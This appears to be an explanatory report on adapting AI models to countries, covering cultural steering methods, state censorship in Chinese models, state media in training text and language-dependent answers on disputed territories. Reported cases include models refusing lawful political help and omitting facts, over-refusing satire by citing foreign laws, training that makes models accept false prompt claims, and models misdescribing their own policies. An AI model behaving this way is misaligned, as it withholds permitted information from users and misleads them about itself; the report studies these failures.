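A developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores for the possible answers just before it picks one. Dao-Sy and colleagues built a method that does this. It gives the model each dilemma once without naming a country and four more times with a persona to adopt, based on World Values Survey data: a younger, a middle-aged and an older resident, and one for the country as a whole. It then moves the model's score towards the personas' average and blends in the average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

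They tested this on seven open models, using 310 car dilemmas for each of 20 countries. The distance between the models' choices and people's choices fell by 10% to 24% on six models and by 3% on the smallest. On Phi-4, it fell to 0.346. They also tested it on opinion surveys from 15 countries, where the Jensen-Shannon similarity between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and people's answers rose from 0.63 to 0.68.

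Dao-Sy and colleagues then tested the method with the wrong country's profile. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method had reduced the distance by more than 0.06, and replacing the target country's profile with that of a random country, or of the country most unlike the target, increased it by at most 0.003. With a larger version of Qwen, the wrong profile increased it by about 0.02. So nearly all the improvement on the smaller model had little to do with which country the personas came from. Averaging several answers makes a model's choices less extreme, and Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that less extreme choices score better on their measure. Every study of steering should include a wrong-country test, because without one it is easy to mistake less extreme answers for answers that reflect a country's values.

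### Changing internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layers use. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. A researcher gives the model pairs of texts that describe the same dilemma but end in opposite choices, such as keeping religious holidays at work or replacing them. The researcher averages the differences between the activations for the two choices to get a direction, then adds a multiple of it as the model runs to push the model towards one choice. This requires access to the model's internals, so a ministry could do it with an open model but not with ChatGPT.

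Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used 600 such dilemmas, half to find and tune the directions and half to test them. They steered three small open models towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam along the two axes of the map that Tao and colleagues used. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival", which stresses security, to "self-expression", which includes accepting homosexuality. On average, combining steering with a detailed description of the country brought the models closer to the survey data than either method alone.

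However, steering the models along one axis also moved them along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit of intended movement. Adding the country description reduced this unintended movement to 0.53 units for Llama but only to about 0.73 for the other two models.

Countries show a similar link, with a correlation of 0.47 between the two axes in the human data. But a developer may want to change only one thing. Steering a model towards traditional values so that it respects Egyptian views of family duty might also make it less accepting of homosexuality. A user who asks what rights gay people have would then get a different answer because of a change meant for the daughter with an ageing mother. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a test that covered only family questions would miss it.

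Steering can also make a model less capable. Gemma, the most steerable of the three, answered 60.8% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test before steering and 53.0% under the strongest combination. All three models are very small by current standards, so both problems may be smaller or larger in a frontier model.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to open-ended writing in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They looked for patterns in the activations that carry information about 22 countries, then strengthened the patterns for one country while the model wrote. Two AI judges compared this text with what the model wrote when the user only stated her country. For Gemma-2-9B, the judges found the steered text truer to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less true in 24%, with the rest tied. Egypt was among the exceptions, with 5 wins and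 11 losses in 25 comparisons. It was no longer an exception when the researchers combined steering with naming the country.

These patterns concern things like olive oil, tea, cuisine and political institutions. Mentioning olives may well improve a story set in Greece, but a method's ability to add such details is weak evidence about whether it would change what a model tells a Greek woman she owes her mother.

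### Post-training

The deepest of these methods changes the model's weights by training it on examples of good answers. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 short scenarios based on published guides to the customs of 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the right advice is for the host to put it aside and open it later. The researchers trained three open models on nearly 6,000 of the scenarios, from 67 countries, and tested them on others.

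After training, the share of free-form answers that fitted the local custom rose by 11.8 percentage points for Llama, 10.0 for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen. It also rose, by somewhat less, for eight countries left out of the training, so the models had learned something more general than a list of customs. But no model scored above 79% when given only the country's name. These customs have an agreed right answer, and contested values are presumably harder.

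As a side effect, the training taught the models to go along with any claim in the prompt about a country, even when it was false. When Arif and colleagues gave the models false information, such as a statement that Indonesians open presents immediately, the models gave the right advice in 17% to 41% of cases before training but only 4% to 15% afterwards. Adding training examples in which the right answer corrects a false claim raised the figure to between 85% and 92%, although the models then followed true statements slightly less often.

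This matters for local versions because a ministry or business would describe its country in the system prompt, and a model that is easy to steer to the country's values can also be easily steered by an official's mistaken description of them. Untrained models accepted the false claim especially often when it was attributed to a guide to local customs, resisting it in at most 7.5% of cases.

Specialized training doesn't guarantee a good match either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model made for Arabic, on respondents from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. When asked to predict their answers, Jais moved 0.022 further away from them, while the four general-purpose models all moved closer, by 0.036 to 0.121. Jais is far smaller than those models, so the result is better evidence of what a ministry could expect from a small local model than of the effect of Arabic training.

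### Whether survey scores predict advice

Nearly all these results depend on the assumption that a model's survey answers reveal something stable about it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind this: that the answers don't depend on how the researcher designs the test, that a model's match with a culture on a few issues predicts its match on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. It concludes that survey-based methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

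The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and changed the examples in their prompts, and the pattern of scores across countries hardly changed, with correlations above 0.96. Dang and colleagues had more trouble with direct survey questions. Llama refused 10% of them under a simple country prompt and 30% under a detailed one, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. Averaging such answers would partly measure the models' reluctance to answer.

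The second assumption looks doubtful because the models did much better on religion than on trust in institutions. A developer who tested an Egyptian version on questions about God could easily overestimate how well it handles questions about courts or inheritance.

For people seeking advice, the most serious problem is that models are better at choosing a locally appropriate answer than at writing one. When Arif and colleagues named only the country, the models picked the appropriate option 76% to 87% of the time, but their free-form advice was appropriate only 58% to 75% of the time. People show a similar gap between their survey answers and their choices. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese respondents both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, and the survey answers significantly predicted the choices for six of the ten values, though a study this small may have missed some real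 links. Even a model that matched a country's survey answers perfectly might give advice that people there wouldn't find sensible.

### Stereotypes

Prompting a model to answer as someone from a country can produce a caricature of its people. When Luther and Brown prompted models for Japan, the answers strongly favoured following company rules and gave little importance to free time. The prompt moved the free-time answers further from the real Japanese scores. Wedgwood and colleagues note that Durmus and colleagues had also seen models justify their answers with stereotypes when prompted for a country. Personas in general tend to exaggerate, and Dao-Sy and colleagues cite research finding that giving a model a social identity shifts its moral choices substantially more than the same identity shifts people's.

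A similarity score detects a stereotype only if the stereotype is wrong about the majority. A model that told every Egyptian user that children should care for their parents would score well on that question. If it also assumed that daughters should provide the care, the score wouldn't change, because the survey question was about children in general. The more uniform a country's opinion, the higher a stereotype scores and the less the score shows about how the model treats people who disagree.

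### Asking residents

A better test would have people who live in a country read open-ended answers without knowing how the developer produced them. The studies of open-ended answers described here relied mainly on AI judges. Arif and colleagues compared their AI judges with three people, who agreed with the judges about 86% of the time. But the task was to check whether an answer matched a written custom, which is easier than deciding whether it suits people who live in the country.

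To test an Egyptian version, a developer could collect a few hundred real questions from Egyptians and have the model answer each one four times: with no country named, with Egypt named, with the proposed Egyptian version, and with a version made for another country. Removing place names from the answers would stop raters from rewarding an answer just for mentioning the Nile. Egyptian raters would then compare the answers in pairs and say which would help them more, whether either assumed something untrue about their family, and whether either made Egyptians look ridiculous. A local lawyer would check the legal facts separately, since most residents don't know them.

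The sample would have to include enough young people, Christians, rural residents and others who might disagree with the majority, and the developer should report their ratings separately. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the test could distinguish a 60% preference for the Egyptian version from an even split, but could not reliably distinguish a 55% preference. The developer would need a sample of similar size for each group it reports separately.

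The test can show more if the other country is similar to Egypt. An Egyptian version would beat a Dutch one fairly easily, because models handle large contrasts well. If Egyptians rated a Jordanian version just as highly as their own, the developer would have made a regional default and shouldn't sell it to the ministry as an Egyptian one.

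## Whether local versions entrench state censorship

Critics worry that launching a version of a model for one country gives the government there something specific to ask the company to change. If the company removes or softens some answers, users may not notice, because an answer with a paragraph missing still looks complete. The restricted answers could then influence what people believe, and some could end up in the text that later models learn from.

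Most of the evidence comes from China, where companies must register chatbots with a regulator before launching them. It is good evidence of how censorship affects a model's answers, but much weaker evidence on whether a version of ChatGPT adapted for another country would also be censored. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a global model's answers before and after a company launched a local version.

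### What a local version adds to a government's power

By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with China's internet regulator, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia. The regulator also intervenes after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign it ran between April and July 2025. The regulator reported afterwards that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Its demands therefore affected both the text that models learn from and the filters on their answers.

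A government can also forbid a global version. The Indian minister's complaint about Gemini concerned the ordinary product, and Google still promised to act.

Defenders of a single default are probably right that a local version makes a government's censorship demands easier to grant, though a determined government can impose censorship without one. A local version can also make the government a paying customer, as in the UAE project. A ministry that writes its own system prompt may not need to ask the company for anything.

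### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

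A user who gets a refusal can at least tell that something is missing. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Some answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

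The evidence of deliberate falsehood is weaker than the evidence of refusal. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. All models sometimes invent facts about people they have little information on, so the answer about Liu Xiaobo may have been an ordinary error.

Omissions are hard to count because somebody has to decide what a complete answer would contain. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by studying DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study compares the reasoning with the answer on 646 sensitive topics, so a fact that appears only in the reasoning is a likely omission.

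In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found some refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to the provider's domestic audience. A model typically either refused to answer or omitted information, rarely both. An audit that counts only refusals could therefore make a heavily restricted model look open.

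### Deliberate restriction and absorbed bias

A model may leave out information because its developer trained it to, or because censors had already removed material from the text it was trained on. A company can remove its own restrictions fairly easily, but it can't train a model on articles that went unpublished out of fear.

Pan and Xu tried to determine whether censored Chinese training text explained the refusals. If it did, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The difference between Chinese and foreign models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. This second result is less convincing evidence against the training-text explanation, because censorship would leave gaps in the training text on exactly the sensitive subjects.

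The version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least of the four models, was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, though Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. Their study is observational, so it can't prove the cause. But gaps in a newspaper archive seem unlikely to teach a model to apologize and decline, so deliberate restriction is the most likely explanation for most of the refusals.

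### Withholding more than the censors would

Research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism and focused on posts that could lead to collective action. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots make the same distinction. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

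| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

One Chinese model, Kimi, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organize people in support of the government, which suggests that both organizing and dissent can trigger refusals.

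Across the three settings, the Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without asking for help to mobilize anyone. Mistaking criticism for mobilization doesn't explain these refusals, because when Liu, Yu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four recognized criticism as non-mobilizing 95% of the time.

The refusals may come from companies' caution about vague rules, a side effect of safety training on related subjects, or the training text, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a government that gets a narrow restriction into a model may end up with a much broader one. In one extreme case, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

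Restriction is also harder to notice in the users' own language. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English.

### State media in global models

A single worldwide default doesn't keep state influence out, because models from every country learn from text that governments have shaped. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages from about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political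 leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text by blocking official websites.

Waight and colleagues then continued training Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

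The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The effect also appeared with questions from real users.

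These comparisons show that answers differ between languages, but not which answers are more accurate, and English text has its own slants. Even without state influence, Chinese writers may think better of their country than foreigners do. But a similar pattern appears across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In those with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English. This is only a correlation, but together with the Llama experiment, it makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that models absorb bias from their training text.

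The same thing could happen to the question about gay rights. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that Russian law suppresses one side of the subject, so Russian-language web text mostly reflects the state's view. TildeOpen's developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data, but removing some of what the state published can't restore what Russians were afraid to write.

### When global models apply other countries' laws

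Global models sometimes also behave as if a country's repressive laws applied to users outside it. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten countries. They sent the requests in English from Australia. The models refused 34% of the requests about five countries that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and 14% of those about five freer countries.

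The average conceals large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, according to Fortune's report on the audit, Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although it had no information about where the user was.

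The Oversight Board could not determine why the models refused. They may have done so without any government asking. Models may learn from their training text that criticizing a king is dangerous, or companies may train them to respect local laws too broadly. A flyer can get someone arrested in Bangkok, so a warning would have been sensible. The audit used few prompts and didn't test whether the user's own location or language made a difference, so it provides no direct evidence about local versions.

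Other results are more encouraging for global models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Ten treated these claims much like other political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests about China and only 70% of the harmless comparison requests. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the US models refused 15% of requests to organize people but only 0.5% of those that expressed an opinion. Recent American models therefore seem fairly willing to state unwelcome facts about China but more hesitant to help people act on them.

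### From answers to beliefs and later models

The idea that restricted answers change what people believe is the least tested part of the worry. Experiments have shown that chatbots can persuade people, but none of the audits described here measured what users believed afterwards. Pan and Xu expect the greatest harm to people who know little about a subject and ask out of curiosity. Someone who already knows about Tiananmen would learn from a restricted answer mainly that the model is censored.

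An older experiment suggests that censorship can work even when people have a way around it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half never used it, and those who did hardly read any foreign news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and political beliefs changed. A restricted chatbot could similarly limit what people learn, even when they have access to other sources, by never giving them a reason to look further.

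There is more evidence that one model's restrictions can spread to others, though not that local versions have caused this. If a company trains a restriction into a model's weights instead of adding a separate filter, the restriction may pass to every copy. Pan and Xu give the example of GeoGPT, an assistant for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, which raised concerns about censorship outside China. Even the Swiss developers of Apertus used a Qwen model to score answers to contested questions. Restrictions can also spread through language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* finds signs of censorship in every model it tests and warns that this exposes Chinese speakers abroad to manipulation that would once have affected mainly people in China.

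### The case for offering a restricted version

A restricted model can still give people a lot of information. DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions, but they chose most of the questions because the subjects were sensitive. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found in 2024 that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. These findings support the argument for complying with local law to keep a service available.

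Whether this justifies a local version depends on what people could use without it. ChatGPT has been blocked in China since February 2023, so a restricted version there would compete with Chinese models that are already censored. Where people can already use the global version, a restricted one would give them little additional information and might eventually replace the global one.

Defenders of local versions can also reasonably argue that notices expose censorship and that open models may supply what is missing. But both are most useful to people who are already suspicious. The Beijing students had free access to uncensored news and mostly ignored it. Some open models are also censored, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

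A better answer also doesn't protect anyone from the law. A woman who gets a protest flyer from an open model on her laptop can still go to prison for handing it out. A hosted local version may increase her risk if it keeps a record of her request where the police can demand it. Pan and Xu also mention that repeated blocked questions might lead a service to suspend a user's account, which would discourage people from testing the limits.

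### What each safeguard interrupts

The main proposals interrupt different steps between a local version and public belief.

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-omission notices | Users not noticing that something is missing | They cover only what somebody knowingly removed |
| Published government requests | Governments getting changes quietly | A company that censors itself in advance has no request to publish |
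| Independent audits | Restrictions and absorbed bias going undetected | Auditors can't make a company change anything |
| Refusing to enter a market | The launch of a local version | Users are left with whatever the government permits |

OpenAI has promised notices about omissions that result from legal requirements. The Oversight Board wants companies to also disclose omissions that result from informal government pressure or their own policies, which would close an obvious gap. But the model shouldn't write the notice by itself, because its description of its own policies may be wrong. In the Board's tests, some models' answers described a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models then criticized Trump and King Charles when asked.

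The Board also asks companies to publish the government requests they receive at every stage, including training. This is more demanding than publishing a list of deleted posts, because a request to drop a data source might affect thousands of answers even if it doesn't refer to any specific answer.

A company that stays out of a country's market avoids becoming a censor there, but its training data can still include text from that country's government. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, yet their models still gave more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese.

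Audits are the most useful safeguard because they don't rely on the company's account of itself and can detect bias that nobody intended. With open models, auditors can also examine the model's internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it links to agreement with the Chinese government, and describes 30 neutral questions for measuring how that pattern affects answers. However, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) withholds its political prompts, partly because publishing them could put collaborators with ties to certain countries at risk. As a result, other researchers can't easily check its findings.

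### An audit before and after a launch

To find out whether local versions lead to censorship, auditors would have to start before one launches. They could write a few hundred questions about the country's politics and laws, list the facts a complete answer to each should contain, and record the global model's answers every month. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a similar system that tracks refusals on 421 topics in English and Chinese.

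After the launch, the auditors would put the same questions to both versions, from inside and outside the country, in the local language and in English. They should count refusals, omissions and false statements separately. They would also need to test different kinds of users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports 7,500 conversations in which the researcher randomly assigned the user's politics. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. An audit with one neutral user would have missed that difference. It could also miss a local version that is franker with government supporters than with critics.

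Suppose 80% of the global model's answers are complete before the local version launches. Six months later, the figure is 76% for the global model and 62% for the local version. An ordinary update may explain the global model's 4-point fall, which leaves a 14-point gap attributable to the local version. If that gap comes from subjects the government had asked about, the critics' worry is largely justified. If both versions had fallen to 62%, the government wouldn't have needed a local version to restrict answers. If neither had changed, the worry would look exaggerated, at least for that country.

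Researchers could test the effect on beliefs by randomly giving volunteers one version or the other for a few months and then asking what they know about recent court rulings and protests. They would have to do this where using the fuller version isn't dangerous. Comparing the two versions' answers is easier where both are available, as OpenAI reportedly plans for the UAE. Auditors would first need access to the version made for the government, though.

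## Whether local assistants divide shared knowledge

In 2001 Clyde Wayne Crews, an analyst at the Cato Institute, proposed what he saw as an improvement to the internet: a "splinternet" of separate, privately owned internets, each with its own rules. The word now mostly describes the breakup of the internet along national borders, and critics of local AI models fear that assistants will divide knowledge in the same way.

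Assistants can divide countries by giving them different access to information, following different customs or making conflicting factual claims. For example, an assistant might give a woman in Amsterdam the name of a support group but not give it to a woman in Kampala. An Egyptian answer about an ageing mother might start with her children, while a Dutch one starts with professional carers. One assistant might also say that an event happened while another says that it didn't.

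People with different customs can still argue from shared facts. An Egyptian woman and a Dutch woman can disagree about what daughters owe their mothers while agreeing on what a care home costs. Unequal access to information is more harmful, but someone who has never heard of a support group can still learn about it from a friend abroad. When people in different countries believe different facts, neither side has evidence that the other accepts, so they lose the common ground they need to argue. Unequal access can also lead to different beliefs about facts, since a user whose assistant never mentions a massacre may come to believe that it didn't happen.

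### Disputed territory in 49 languages

The best-known test of whether models give different facts in different languages is BorderLines, a set of multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) took the disputes from Wikipedia and asked models which claimant each territory belonged to, in English and in the claimants' main languages. Where one country was in control, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in its language, but 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. For Crimea, it named Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

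These questions exaggerate the division because they required GPT-4 to pick one country. In its full answers, it told the Russian speaker that other countries recognize Crimea as Ukrainian, and told the Ukrainian speaker that Russia's annexation was illegal. "Belongs to" can also mean either control or legal title, and Russia controls Crimea while Ukraine has legal title to it.

Telling GPT-4 to answer as a citizen of the country where people speak the language widened the gap from 13.7 percentage points to 20.3. Telling it to answer as a UN peacekeeper narrowed the gap to 6.9 points, and it then called Crimea Ukrainian in both languages. But the peacekeeper instruction also created new splits. GPT-4 had given the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but with this instruction its Arabic answer changed to Syria. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a line about neutrality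 to a system prompt will make answers consistent across languages for every border.

Newer models still give different answers in different languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate ten pro-Russian statements about the war in Ukraine and ten matching pro-Ukrainian ones, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian), the average score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The answers favoured Ukraine on average in every language, including Russian. Across 35 countries, people tended to have a better opinion of Russia where answers in their country's language were less pro-Ukrainian (a correlation of 0.57).

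Most of Chupilkin's statements are judgements, such as whether Western sanctions are justified, so his results are better evidence about opinions than about facts. The score for Sango may also partly reflect poor language skills, because a model that processes Sango poorly is likely to give both sides middling ratings.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), whose results now include GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that all 11 models scored lower in Chinese than in English on China's claims in the South China Sea. The shift was towards the end of the scale where the Chinese model DeepSeek scored in both languages.

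The developer's home country matters too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did, while the Chinese models described Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably. However, one description can be more favourable than another without either containing a false sentence. Buyl and colleagues would rather prevent a few models from dominating than have regulators enforce neutrality, which they consider ill-defined. They point out that some democratic theory treats competing viewpoints as healthy.

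National models don't always repeat their governments' claims. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested a Korean, a Chinese and a Japanese model on four disputes, including the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. The Korean model consistently favoured Korea, even when prompted in other languages. The Chinese model favoured China less consistently, and the Japanese model showed no clear bias.

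Some of the variation between languages isn't political. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four open models for ordinary facts in several languages. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the answers, where 0 means identical, was 0.13 for capital cities and 0.41 for people's occupations. BorderLines contains only disputed territories, so it can't show how much of the variation it measures would also appear for undisputed places.

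### What an assistant reads before it answers

Many assistants now search for documents before they answer, which gives governments another way to influence them. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) repeated the BorderLines test with GPT-4o and three other older models, but gave them state media articles to read first. A model's answers differed most between languages when it read only articles that state media publish in English for foreigners, and only from the country whose language the question was in.

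Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent, but these answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the study uses as its standard of accuracy. This standard favours models that use Wikipedia, so the lower-scoring answers may not have been wrong. Consistency is still not enough, because an assistant can give everyone the same wrong answer.

The same study examined FineWeb, a large public collection of training text. State media made up well under 1% of its English pages. Among these state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, partly because independent publishers had begun to block the programs that collect web pages. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all the text. A single global assistant trained on such text can therefore also divide speakers of different languages.

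### Maps and Wikipedia

Map services have long shown different borders to users in different countries. Google Maps has shown Crimea with a solid international border to users in Russia, a dashed line to most others, and no international border to users in Ukraine. Users in India see all of Kashmir inside India, while users elsewhere see dotted lines. Researchers have documented such differences, but nobody seems to have measured whether they change what people believe about a border.

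Showing everyone the same map can also cause trouble. In 2010 a Nicaraguan commander whose troops had entered land claimed by Costa Rica defended himself by citing Google Maps, which showed the land as Nicaraguan. Google admitted that the border on its map was off by up to 2.7 kilometres.

Wikipedia's editions are divided by language rather than country, so Indians and Pakistanis who edit the English article on Kashmir have to settle on one text. Still, when the computer scientists Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle compared 25 editions in 2010, they found that about three quarters of the subjects appeared in only one. An edition with few editors is also easier for a small group to control. In 2021 a report commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that a group of administrators had distorted the Croatian edition for about a decade to suit a nationalist view of history.

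Wikipedia readers act on what they read in their language's edition. When economists added material about Spanish cities to randomly chosen language editions, tourists spent more nights in those cities. But choosing a holiday is very different from deciding who started a war, and the experiment doesn't show that conflicting accounts divide nations. Wikipedia's readers can also open another edition and see who changed what, which a chatbot's users normally can't do.

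### When everybody uses the same assistant

One assistant for the whole world might make people write and think more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. The participants wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

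| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American essays (1 = identical direction of meaning) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program identified the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| How often it did so, emails to the boss only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The suggestions moved Indians towards American writing more than they moved Americans towards Indian writing. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while another who had suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The email result suggests that the change went beyond replacing Indian foods and festivals with Western ones.

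Some of this convergence was almost inevitable, because GPT-4o supplied about half of the Indians' text and two fifths of the Americans', and essays that share an author tend to resemble each other. The similarity scores also come from thousands of pairings of essays by only 118 people, so they are less certain than scores from that many independent pairs would be. There is little sign that the Indians' tastes changed. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 out of 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them, nearly the same share. The experiment didn't test whether participants kept the American style once the suggestions stopped.

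Agarwal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views towards the model's.

Using assistants from different companies may not restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. Among the 25 models it describes in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For DeepSeek-V3, from China, and GPT-4o, from the United States, it was 0.81.

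Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, the level that the original study used as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. In a new test of 15 models, about 80% of metaphors for time involved a river. The test had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting could make the models' answers more varied.

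Neither study compared countries, but together they suggest that two national assistants could contradict each other about a border and still write nearly the same wedding speech. Disagreement about facts and uniformity in writing are separate problems, so a developer can try to preserve differences in how people describe Diwali while giving everybody the same facts about Crimea.

### Three answers about Crimea

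Suppose a company offered one assistant in both Russia and Ukraine, and users in Moscow and Kyiv asked whose territory Crimea is. The company could design the answer in three ways:

| Design | Answer in Moscow | Answer in Kyiv |
|---|---|---|
| One account for all | Crimea is part of Ukraine. Russia has occupied it since 2014. | The same |
| Each country's official account | Crimea rejoined Russia in 2014 after a referendum. | Crimea is part of Ukraine. Russia illegally annexed it in 2014. |
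| Who claims what | Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and bases its claim on a referendum held after its troops took control. Ukraine claims Crimea as part of its internationally recognized territory. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly supported Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. | The same |

A single account works well when strong authority supports it, as international law supports the Ukrainian one. But the user in Moscow learns little from it about why his government disagrees, and he may stop trusting the assistant. The approach is also hard to extend to Kashmir, where no account has similar support.

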